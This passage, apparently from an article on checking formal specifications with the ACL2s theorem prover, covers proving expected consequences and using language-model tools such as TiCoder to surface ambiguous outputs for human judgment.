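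The third method is to prove consequences that the user expects. If a sorting specification is right, the output should have the same length as the input, and its first element should be the smallest number in the list. If ACL2s refutes one of these statements, the specification needs another condition or the user's expectation was mistaken. This method can't catch mistakes that don't affect the chosen consequences. For example, the facts the team proved about the K5 rounder would not have exposed one that always rounded toward zero.

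ACL2 can run the examples, find two outputs that the specification permits and detect a vacuous precondition, all without information about what the user wants. A person who has that information must decide whether an example is right, which of the two outputs is acceptable and which consequences should hold. Language models can suggest examples and consequences, often good ones, but if a model misinterprets the request, its examples will tend to fit the misinterpretation.

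The person may not have to read formulas. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, has a language model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. The user then sees one such input with a possible output and says whether that output is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. ACL2s could generate similar questions about a specification. For the shop's records, it might show two orders from the same day in both possible sequences and let the owner choose between them.

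Questions like these can cover only behaviour that the specification already describes. If a payment system's specification leaves out which employees may issue refunds, no counterexample will reveal the omission, and somebody who knows the business has to think of it.
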